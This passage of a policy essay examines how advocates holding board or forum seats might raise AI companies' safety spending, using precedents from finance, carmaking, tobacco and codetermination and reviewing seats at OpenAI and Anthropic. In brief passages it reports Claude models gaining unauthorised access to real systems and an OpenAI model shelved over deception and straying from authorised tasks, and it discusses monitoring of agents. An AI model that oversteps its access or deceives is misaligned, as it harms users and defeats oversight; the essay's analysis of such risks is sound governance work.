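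FINRA still doesn't catch every fraud. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on the governing board of FINRA's predecessor, and his brokerage was a FINRA member when the fraud collapsed in 2008. FINRA argued that the fraud took place in an advisory business outside its authority.

The SEC's role also matters legally, because courts are wary of letting a private body decide who may stay in business. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private body with FINRA's powers but no government supervisor would have a much weaker legal position.

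Compulsory rules haven't ended competition between brokers. The same is true of San Francisco's restaurants, more than 3,000 of which operate under food safety rules, as Kahn (2026) points out in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

### Car makers

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over their joint work on pollution controls. The federal government had encouraged them to work together. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the department alleged that they had used the arrangement to hold back pollution controls since 1953.

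One example was a device that fed unburned gases from the bottom of the engine back into it and cost buyers between $5 and $10. The department said the companies could have fitted it a year before the 1963 models but agreed to wait. It also said that executives had falsely called further controls "technologically impossible" for 1966 cars, and that the companies fitted them only after outside companies had developed similar devices.

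An agreement to wait is valuable to companies in this position. A carmaker that fits a $10 device to two million cars spends an extra $20 million, and its buyers gain little because they breathe much the same air as everyone else. Fitting the device also proves to regulators that it works, so they can require it of all the other carmakers. If no company goes first, they can all keep saying that it can't be done. The companies had also agreed to share their pollution-control patents without charging royalties, which spreads inventions quickly but gives each company less reason to fund new ones.

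The companies denied the charges, and nobody ever proved them in court. In 1969, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved a settlement in which the companies admitted no liability. The court noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* that a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. Cities and states later brought their own suits, but by 1973 the plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. It is therefore uncertain how much delay the agreement caused.

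The court's 1982 revision of the settlement, the *Modified Final Judgment*, sensibly let the companies keep doing research together but barred them from agreeing to delay installing a device or restrict each other's decisions about when to install it. The original settlement also barred them from presenting a joint position to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982).

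Ending the agreement probably did less for air quality than the law that followed. In 1970 Congress required new cars to emit about 90% less of the main pollutants within several years. Car makers protested and won extensions, but most were fitting catalytic converters by the 1975 model year.

### Cigarette companies

In January 1954, shortly after experiments linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, most of the large American cigarette companies published a joint statement in hundreds of newspapers. They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would run the research, advised by a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry."

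The companies had a different purpose in private. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) describes how John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded their chief executives that supporting science would be better than shunning it. They could make the link between smoking and disease look unsettled by paying for research and amplifying the sceptics. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* records that in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, called the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle".

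SourceWatch's *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports that the board's scientists formally had full responsibility for research policy, though Hill's firm had chosen them and many came from departments that wanted grants. They decided which applications to support, but they didn't control what the committee told the public. A member could therefore approve a sound study of how cells become cancerous, while the committee used the existence of such studies to argue that whether smoking caused cancer was still an open question. Later the industry's lawyers also chose some projects without going through the board.

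Over four decades the committee and its successor gave researchers more than $200 million. Almost all of that would have counted as safety spending on any list that looked only at amounts and titles. The companies dissolved the successor under their 1998 settlement with the states, and Kessler's ruling barred them from re-creating it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*

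Tobacco companies similarly promoted voluntary marketing codes to head off binding rules and keep their access to governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) cites an internal planning document from 1989 that shows the companies knew these codes were ineffective.

### How well do these cases fit AI?

INPO is the most attractive precedent, but it depends on companies sharing the losses from one another's accidents, and AI developers share them only in part. If one developer's model attacked a power grid, politicians might well restrict all five developers. But that developer's customers might also move to a rival the next day, whereas a 1980s utility's customers had no other supplier. No law makes one developer pay for another's accident, either.

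Congress could create a shared liability pool for AI, but liability alone would have to be enormous to change developers' incentives. In the two-firm game, where the prize was worth 100, each firm would match a careful rival only if it expected to lose at least 137.5 in a disaster. If the prize were worth as much as OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that loss would be about $1.2 trillion, more than the company could pay. A smaller pool could still help, because a company that might have to pay for its rival's accident has a good reason to demand inspections of the rival.

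Rivalry also makes the inspections harder to copy. A utility loses little by letting a competitor's engineer into its control room, whereas a Google researcher inside Anthropic could learn how to train a better model. The same problem came up after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, when a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. The commission noted in its final report that oil companies worry more than nuclear operators about giving secrets to competitors. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

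This difficulty is real but may be surmountable. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, and INPO survived, though by then it was twenty years old and its members all sold the same product. AI developers could use embedded evaluators from independent organisations instead of each other's staff, but they would lose some of the benefit, because the people who best understand how to monitor a frontier model mostly work for the companies. Former employees might be a reasonable compromise if they agreed not to join a competitor for a year or two afterwards.

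The poorer understanding of AI's dangers matters less for inspections like INPO's, because they mostly judge how well people do their jobs. An inspector could compare how quickly two companies investigate a suspicious agent without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. But INPO could also draw on decades of reactor engineering to decide what good work looked like. The best current practice in AI may be inadequate, as Stelling and colleagues' grading suggested, so a company could match the best of its rivals and still be unsafe.

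Responsible Care is a worse model, but it may be closer to what AI developers have now. The White House Accord asks companies to set their own minimum standards and hire their own auditors, much as the chemical industry did. The accident results suggest that developers will readily share and use methods that protect their own business, such as ways to stop agents from deleting a customer's files. They will probably do less about harms to people who aren't their customers. An auditor who checks only that a monitoring process exists is unlikely to change that. The auditor would need to test and report how many bad actions the monitoring catches.

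Outsiders also discovered Responsible Care's failure only because the government already made factories report their emissions to the Toxic Release Inventory. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent inventory. A law requiring every developer to report its safety compute and serious incidents in the same format could therefore greatly strengthen a voluntary agreement, even if the law set no minimum.

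FINRA is a better model for enforcement than either, but the Standards Authority that three developers are planning would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and government supervisor. FINRA can also expel one of 3,000 brokers with little effect on the market, while a body with three members could hardly expel Google. Fines would have to be large too. The maximum fine under California's law on safety frameworks, $1 million, is about what Anthropic spent on research every 27 minutes in the first half of 2026.

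The car makers allegedly agreed to delay a safeguard, whereas AI developers who agreed on pacing would delay the dangerous product, so the case is easy to misapply to AI. Antitrust law may treat the two agreements similarly, but their effects on safety are opposite. A closer parallel would be an agreement that no AI developer will introduce a new kind of monitoring until all of them are ready. Such an agreement could sound responsible, but it would remove the pressure that a single careful company puts on the rest.

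AI executives are unlikely to repeat the tobacco companies' denials, since several of them warn about their products more loudly than their critics do. Developers could more easily repeat the cigarette companies' control of research, for instance through a jointly financed research fund. The fund's scientists would be in a much better position than the 1954 board if they could choose to study the funders' models and publish the results without permission.

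## How could someone with a seat get more spent on safety?

An advocate with a seat can use only the powers that come with it, and has to know why the company isn't already spending more. Executives who think the risk is small and executives who accept the risk but fear losing to a rival need different arguments.

### What each power can do to a budget

Some seats give their holders only information. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. An assessor might find that a monitoring team asked for ten people and got two. The assessor can't hire the other eight, but a director who can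 may not know about the request.

An adviser can also make the case for ten people directly to the executives before they decide. The executives can still ignore it, and a confidentiality agreement may stop the adviser from complaining in public.

Choosing what people vote on can matter more than having a vote. Suppose a company spends 6% of its research compute on safety. Three of its seven directors prefer that figure, two prefer 8% and two prefer 12%. A motion for 12% loses 5–2, because 6% is closer to what the two who prefer 8% want. A motion for 9.5% passes 4–3, because it is closer to 8% than 6% is. An advocate who writes the motion could therefore raise spending by 3.5 percentage points without changing anyone's mind, provided nobody else proposes 8% first.

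A single vote on a board of seven decides the outcome only if the other six directors split evenly. If each of them independently had a 20% chance of supporting more safety spending, they would split evenly about 8% of the time, and if each had a 50% chance, about 31% of the time. Real directors influence each other, so much of a director's power probably comes from persuading colleagues before the vote.

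A veto affects the safety budget indirectly, by making it expensive to spend too little. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Suppose someone has to certify that documentation, and a stalled run wastes $20 million of chip time each week. A manager would pay $5 million for tests that clear the run a week sooner. OpenAI's monitoring system could create a similar incentive. The Next Web reports that a run stops if staff can't clear an alert within 30 minutes, so having too few people on call would delay training. But a veto only encourages spending on work that helps a project get approved, which may not include long-term research.

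A funder can pay for work that the company wouldn't choose to do, and can attach conditions to the money. But grants are small compared with what the company spends. A $10 million grant is 0.1% of a $10 billion compute budget, though it would pay ten researchers for a year at $1 million each.

### Why is the company not spending more?

If leaders doubt the risk, evidence from real incidents is the most useful thing to bring them. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. One cause was the Hugging Face break-in. The other, according to The Next Web, was that test results from 7 August were so strong that OpenAI couldn't rule out a "critical" cyber risk from its unreleased Astra model. The break-in might have changed less if Astra had been weaker.

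Anthropic at first reacted differently to the same events, pointing to a 186-page report on its own risks and arguing that it didn't need to pause while its safeguards held. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and the changes the company made in the month after reporting them. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. By mid-September Amodei was citing the OpenAI incident as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

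Executives can easily dismiss a rival's accident as the rival's fault. An advocate might do better to ask whether their own company's monitoring would have caught the same behaviour, and how many hours it would have taken. If nobody knows, the advocate could propose finding out as a first project, since it would cost little.

More evidence of danger won't do much to persuade leaders who already accept the danger and fear falling behind. They need their rivals to make a matching commitment. An advocate could quote both leading companies' own statements to them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports "collective action among frontier labs", combined with government measures that change the companies' incentives. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, he also called on governments to require other developers to do the same. The advocate could then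 propose something more specific, such as raising safety's share of compute from 6% to 8% if two named rivals make the same increase on the same day.

Some executives accept the risk and could find the money, but don't see anything useful to buy. In 2023, Amodei felt much the same about a slowdown. The best answer is a list of projects, each with a price, a date and a result that would count as failure. Suppose a company runs $2 billion of internal agent work a year and monitors half of it. If monitoring costs about 20% as much as the work it covers, as OpenAI found, monitoring the other half would cost roughly $200 million a year. An executive can judge that proposal more easily than a general request to take safety more seriously.

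A company might also have spare compute but too few safety researchers to use it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes letting developers meet part of a minimum for safety compute by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

The last obstacle is that if nobody can measure safety spending, a manager gets no credit for increasing it and no blame for cutting it. Lacking spending figures, outsiders have tried counting publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* describes collecting the titles of each company's research and having a language model judge which were about safety. It warns against reading much into the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two companies, because DeepMind's titles came from an index of papers and the others' came from the front pages of their websites.

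A common definition would be much better, and it has to cover total spending as well as safety spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything spent on developing a model, so that companies can't leave out inconvenient activities. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, including 6 on safety and 40 on failed experiments. If it leaves out the failed experiments, its reported safety share rises from 6% to 10%.

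To avoid arguments about what counts as safety, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the results, and most of the code, of any work they count towards the minimum. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter most.

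People don't always give their real reason for refusing to spend more on safety. If an executive says the company would fall behind, a fairly good way to check is to propose an increase that its closest rivals would match. An executive who turns that down probably has another objection.

### Evidence still leaves a problem of trust

If an alarming incident convinces both firms in the earlier game that they would lose 150 rather than 50 in a disaster, their prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and cooperation becomes possible.

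The firms may still not become careful, because each has to be 92% sure that the other will be careful too. A firm that is only 70% sure gets about 26 on average by being careful and about 30 by cutting corners. Both firms could therefore believe the evidence and prefer that everyone be careful, yet keep cutting corners.

So the advocate still needs a matching commitment, which the evidence makes easier to keep. At the higher expected loss, a firm that secretly broke its promise would get 38.5 instead of 40. The margin is narrow, so auditors would still be useful.

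The evidence also has to convince both firms. If only one comes to expect a loss of 150, the other still cuts corners, and the convinced firm does best to cut corners too. This favours a seat in a forum over a seat inside one company, because an advocate in a forum can present the same evidence to several developers at once.

### What to ask for, from easiest to hardest

1. *Publish the safety share.* Anthropic has done this for one week and could do it every quarter. A company can publish its figure without any rival's consent, and the main cost is possible embarrassment.
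2. *Agree a definition.* This takes staff time, and each company will favour the definition that flatters it. For antitrust reasons, developers should show their actual budgets to an auditor and not to each other.
3. *Match increases.* Here companies start giving up compute or people that they would have used for something else.
4. *Pay into a pooled fund by formula.* A formula such as 1% of research spending is better than a yearly pledge, because the payment grows with the company and nobody has to win the argument again each year. Companies may resist this more than matching, since they lose control of the money.
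5. *Tie spending to capability thresholds.* Companies would promise to spend more once their models can do certain things, without knowing when that will be or how tight money will be at the time.
6. *Require board approval.* For example, executives might need the board's consent to let the safety share fall below an agreed level. This is probably the hardest to get, because it takes power away from the people who have to agree to it.

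Some of the harder requests can be met only after the easier ones. For instance, two companies can't match each other's increases in safety spending until they agree on what counts as safety spending.

IFP, a think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk, policy should encourage developers to move resources out of the risky activities. Developers could put those resources into research that makes automation safer, or into spreading AI's benefits by serving more customers and building new applications. A company under commercial pressure would presumably choose the second option, so an advocate who wants more safety spending would have to get a minimum for safety written into the rule.

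The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute for published safety work and raise it to perhaps 25% if the arrangement produced safety progress without much capabilities progress. The 5% is a share of all compute, including compute used to serve customers, so it would be more than Anthropic's 6% of research compute unless research took up more than five-sixths of the total.

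If an advocate starts with the easiest request, a company may publish one figure and consider the matter closed. Executives are unusually willing to act in the weeks after a serious incident, so I think an advocate should ask then for a threshold or a board rule before definitions, which companies can agree on at any time.

### What happened when workers got board seats

Many European countries require larger companies to give workers some board seats, a system called codetermination. Economists have studied whether this helps workers get what they want, such as higher pay. Their studies are the best available evidence on what a permanent minority on a board can achieve.

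The cleanest German test comes from a change in the law in August 1994. Until then, every stock corporation had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. The change exempted small corporations founded afterward, but older ones had to continue. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared corporations founded within two years on either side of the change. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

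They found no measurable effect on pay. Their estimates of the wage premium ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and they could rule out an effect above about 4%. Workers didn't get a larger share of the company's income either. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, more capital, although opponents of codetermination had predicted that it would discourage investment.

This is only a moderately good comparison for safety budgets. Supervisory boards don't set wages, so worker directors were trying to influence something that other people decided. But the boards often have to approve large investments, and a compute budget is more like an investment than a wage. Most board votes are reportedly unanimous, which may mean that worker directors win concessions before the vote or that they go along with the majority.

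Holding half the seats may do more. Jäger and colleagues cite an older study in which Svejnar found wages about 6% higher in iron, steel and mining after a 1951 law gave workers in those industries equal representation. The study used industry averages, so other changes in those industries could explain part of the difference.

Finland tried a much weaker rule, with more encouraging results. From 1991, workers in firms with at least 150 employees had a right to representation, but each firm could negotiate the form. Most chose an advisory council. If the two sides couldn't agree, workers could take 20% of the seats on a board or management group, but had no say in who ran the company or what managers earned. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared firms above and below the cutoff before and after the law.

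The share of workers who involuntarily lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce fell by about 2 percentage points a year, or 14%. Labour productivity rose by about 7%, with a margin of error from just above zero to about 13%. The representatives had told the researchers that avoiding layoffs was one of their main aims, so they seem to have got some of what they wanted by talking. Finland was in a deep recession at the time, and the same councils might have achieved less in a boom.

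*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews the wider evidence and puts the effect on wages at between zero and 1.5%. It also reports surveys in which most worker representatives felt they lacked real power over decisions. One likely reason is that shareholders can always outvote a minority. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) adds that a study of large French firms found similar results, even though French workers and managers get on much worse than German ones.

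A lone safety advocate on a board of seven has a smaller share of the seats than German workers do, and no union to call a strike. The company can also stop inviting the advocate, whereas the law guarantees the workers' seats. I therefore expect a minority seat to do little where the advocate and the company want opposite things. The Finnish results suggest that it can do more where managers lack information they would act on, such as how many of their agents are unmonitored.

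### An estimate of what a seat is worth

Suppose an advocate joins an industry forum that has a 30% chance of ever deciding on members' safety budgets. If it does, the advocate has a 10% chance of swinging the decision, and doing so would move 4% of one developer's $10 billion compute budget to safety. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.04 × $10 billion, or $12 million.

These inputs are guesses. The result is an average of a 97% chance that the seat changes nothing and a 3% chance that it moves $400 million. The table shows how much the result depends on each guess.

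| Change to the example | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| No change | $12 million |
| 5% chance that the forum decides on budgets | $2 million |
| 1% chance of swinging the decision | $1.2 million |
| Both of these lower chances | $200,000 |
| 1 point of compute moves instead of 4 | $3 million |
| $40 billion budget | $48 million |
| Five developers with $10 billion each | $60 million |

The 30% looks generous, since none of the agreements developers have signed sets an amount for safety. But Anthropic alone was spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though much of that went to serving customers. A forum that did set budgets for all five developers could shift a lot of money to safety.

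The estimated gain falls to $6 million if the company meets half of the increase by relabelling existing work. Somebody else would also probably have taken the seat. If that person had an 8% chance of changing the decision, this advocate adds only 2 percentage points, worth $2.4 million before allowing for relabelling.

The direct cost is perhaps $1 million a year for the advocate's time and some staff. At $12 million, the seat would justify that cost even if the advocate had to wait several years for the decision. With both of the lower chances in the table, the seat wouldn't cover the cost of its first three months.

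Indirect losses could be larger. A seat may require the advocate to keep quiet about what they learn, or to give up other work, as Christiano gave up government model evaluations when he joined the OpenAI Foundation. The advocate's presence may also make the company look more careful than it is. Suppose Congress might pass a law that moved 4 percentage points of compute to safety at all five developers, each with a $10 billion budget. That law would be worth $2 billion. If legislators saw the advocate in the forum and concluded that the industry was handling the problem, and the law's chances fell by just 0.6 percentage points, that would cancel the whole $12 million.

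## What have seats in AI companies and forums changed?

The record of real seats since 2017 gives a rough check on the guesses behind the estimate of what a seat is worth. The six cases in the table range from a human rights group holding an ordinary membership to a trust that chooses most of a company's directors. Nearly all the visible effects are on what companies monitor, publish or release. Effects on spending are harder to find, partly because the companies don't publish their safety budgets.

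| Seat | Main power | Visible effect on safety spending | Visible effect on disclosure or releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy on OpenAI's board, 2017–21 | One board vote | None that anyone can trace | None that anyone can trace |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, November 2023 | Dismissing the chief executive | Possibly a fall afterwards | None |
| OpenAI's safety committee, from 2024 | Halting a release | None disclosed | One shelved release, which executives may have decided on themselves |
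| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from 2023 | Choosing four of seven directors | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Seeing inside and publishing | Probably more monitoring at OpenAI | Two critical public reports |
| Access Now in the Partnership on AI, to 2020 | Taking part in discussions | None | None that Access Now could find |

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

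In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, $30 million over three years. Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board, and he and one other director would oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

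Karnofsky had a larger share of the votes than most safety advocates get. In early 2018, after Elon Musk left the board, OpenAI named four directors: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Karnofsky. But the other three were co-founders of OpenAI and could outvote him whenever they agreed.

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly for the relationship. It thought a few leading AI research organisations would be essential to making the technology safe, and that working closely with one might lead to more safety research there and make the subject more respectable elsewhere. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research, as long as there was promising work to do. The money was for general support, so OpenAI didn't have to spend any of it on safety.

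It is hard to identify anything Karnofsky changed at OpenAI. He apparently kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. This may have helped shape OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promises to assist a careful rival. But while he was on the board, OpenAI also created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which greatly increased the commercial pressure on it. Open Philanthropy said at the start that it would ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but the public evidence still doesn't show whether it did.

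OpenAI would probably have done a good deal of safety research without the grant. It already employed Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy and, according to its disclosure, lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky therefore already had informal ways of influencing OpenAI's research, so the board seat added less to his influence than it would have to a stranger's. These ties also gave outsiders a reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy could judge OpenAI impartially. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and several colleagues founded Anthropic.

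Open Philanthropy could have reserved its money for safety research, which OpenAI had first approached it about funding. It proposed the larger partnership in response. If a researcher cost $500,000 a year, $10 million a year would have paid for 20 safety researchers. Open Philanthropy gave up that fairly reliable gain for a chance to influence the whole organisation.

That was a reasonable bet, given how large OpenAI became. In 2025 it spent about $19 billion on research and development, so raising the safety share by 0.2 percentage points for that one year would have shifted $38 million to safety, more than the grant itself. But there is no public sign that the seat had such a lasting effect.

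Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the seat might have helped OpenAI more than it helped safety. He reasoned that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

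The premise now looks doubtful, because OpenAI later reported about $130 million in total donations, and $30 million is nearly a quarter of that. The conclusion could still be right. A young researcher worried about AI might well have taken Karnofsky's presence as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work. Nobody has measured the effects of this endorsement. It was useful if such people did safety research there, but it may have done harm if they mostly helped OpenAI build more capable models sooner.

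### The board that dismissed Altman

Seats on OpenAI's nonprofit board carried the most formal power of any in these cases, because the board could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

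Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, so the directors were not, at least officially, trying to get more spent on safety. But trust and safety are hard to separate, because directors can't oversee safety if they don't believe what executives tell them about it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied by citing the review's conclusion.

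The board's decision to remove Altman lasted four days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had a lot of money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors had given them very little explanation to weigh against that. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

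These events may have reduced safety spending. People familiar with the Superalignment team said its shortage of compute got worse afterward. Growing demand for ChatGPT could also explain the shortage, but Sutskever, the team's co-leader, had just lost a fight with the chief executive. He would probably have been in a better position to argue for compute if he hadn't voted to remove Altman.

If OpenAI's directors had not dismissed Sam Altman, they would have kept their seats for a while, but it isn't clear what they would have achieved with them. The dismissal might have held if they had explained it to the staff and found a successor the staff would accept. Mira Murati, their interim chief executive, soon called for Altman's return.

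I think the episode is better evidence about removing a popular chief executive than about what boards can do in general. Employees who would resign over Altman's removal might well accept a six-week delay to a model, especially if colleagues they trusted had found the problem that caused it.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month it dissolved the Superalignment team. In an update for the Paris summit the following February, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved any safety concerns.

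The restructuring of October 2025 gave that power a firmer basis. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it after winning 20 concessions, by the count in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The campaign still thought the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. In a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) treats as most important the concession that the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

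Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can also require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures. This is its most direct influence on the budget, because any extra testing it requires costs money. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted by LAist, said the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, should also be better informed than the directors felt in 2023. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reports that he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and that he receives everything the company regularly sends its directors and anything else it gives them about safety and security.

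Another condition, on independence, required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment to the Foundation, without a vote on the company's board, about seven weeks before that deadline. So the attorneys general may have helped create an opening for a safety specialist.

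Christiano (2026) explained why he took the seat in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and he didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. A director who says this when joining lends a company less credibility than Open Philanthropy did in 2017, when it described OpenAI's leaders as apparently "highly value-aligned with us".

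Less than three weeks after Christiano's statement, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

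This clearly affected a release, and OpenAI lost time. It doesn't show that OpenAI devoted more money, staff or compute to safety. It's also unclear whether the committee had anything to do with it, because Jain cited the company's own standards and executives can hold a model back by themselves. The executives may have expected the committee to object, in which case it influenced the decision without using its power. But they had other good reasons to be careful. After the Hugging Face break-in, another model that strayed from its instructions could have been disastrous for OpenAI, and business customers don't want such a model.

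There is no public case of the committee stopping a release that executives wanted. In September, Сизов (2026) noted in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents. He may have acted privately, but Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it doesn't have to publish much. If the committee published a yearly count of the changes and delays it had requested, outsiders could at least tell whether it was intervening.

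### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic says this legal form doesn't make directors answerable to the public, and that it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make them more accountable. The trust owns a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how this right was to expand gradually. The trust can now elect four of the seven directors.

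The trust's majority is not guaranteed, because employees make the final decision on one of those four seats if a board committee rejects the trust's choice. 凤凰网 reports that employees also decide if the trust tries to remove that director without cause. If the employees side with the founders, who elect the other three directors, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven seats. This is probably what Mowshowitz (2026) means by saying in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

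Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that can challenge the trust, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Nasdaq normally requires independent directors in this role, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. That exemption allowed an executive to join the committee.

One of the trust's four board seats was also empty in late October. A vote that split the three directors it had chosen from the other three would have been a tie. loops notes that, under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive would have broken it.

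Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The trust could have a good deal of influence over the budget if those decisions include large compute purchases, but very little if they cover only mergers and changes to the charter.

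It is also hard to know what the trustees want. Their public role is to choose directors and advise the company on AI's benefits and risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four in office in October: Stubbs; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was among the first trustees but left in 2024 to work for the government.

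According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and none may have a financial stake in it. These rules protect trustees' independence only while they serve. Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar may have been independent as a trustee, but trustees who might later want a job at the company have some reason not to annoy it. A waiting period of a year or two before former trustees could work there would reduce that incentive.

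The trust's clearest effect is on who sits on the board. It chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL reports that the two make up the board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic cited Narasimhan's work developing more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Someone used to long drug trials might well support longer testing of AI models, but there is no public evidence that Narasimhan or the trust has changed what Anthropic spends on safety.

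The trust also didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its unilateral safety promise in February 2026. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed this among nine complaints about the company's record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the complaints alongside Amodei's reply, which listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and blocking more biology requests. In that summary, neither Calvin nor Amodei credits or blames the trust. The trust may have influenced some of these decisions privately, or agreed with all of them.

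Anthropic's largest promise of money for the public has little to do with the trust or with safety. In October, the company said it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake that would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected for the listing. Kahn reports that the fund is separate from the trust. Its possible uses include donations to charities and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, so most of the money may never reach safety research.

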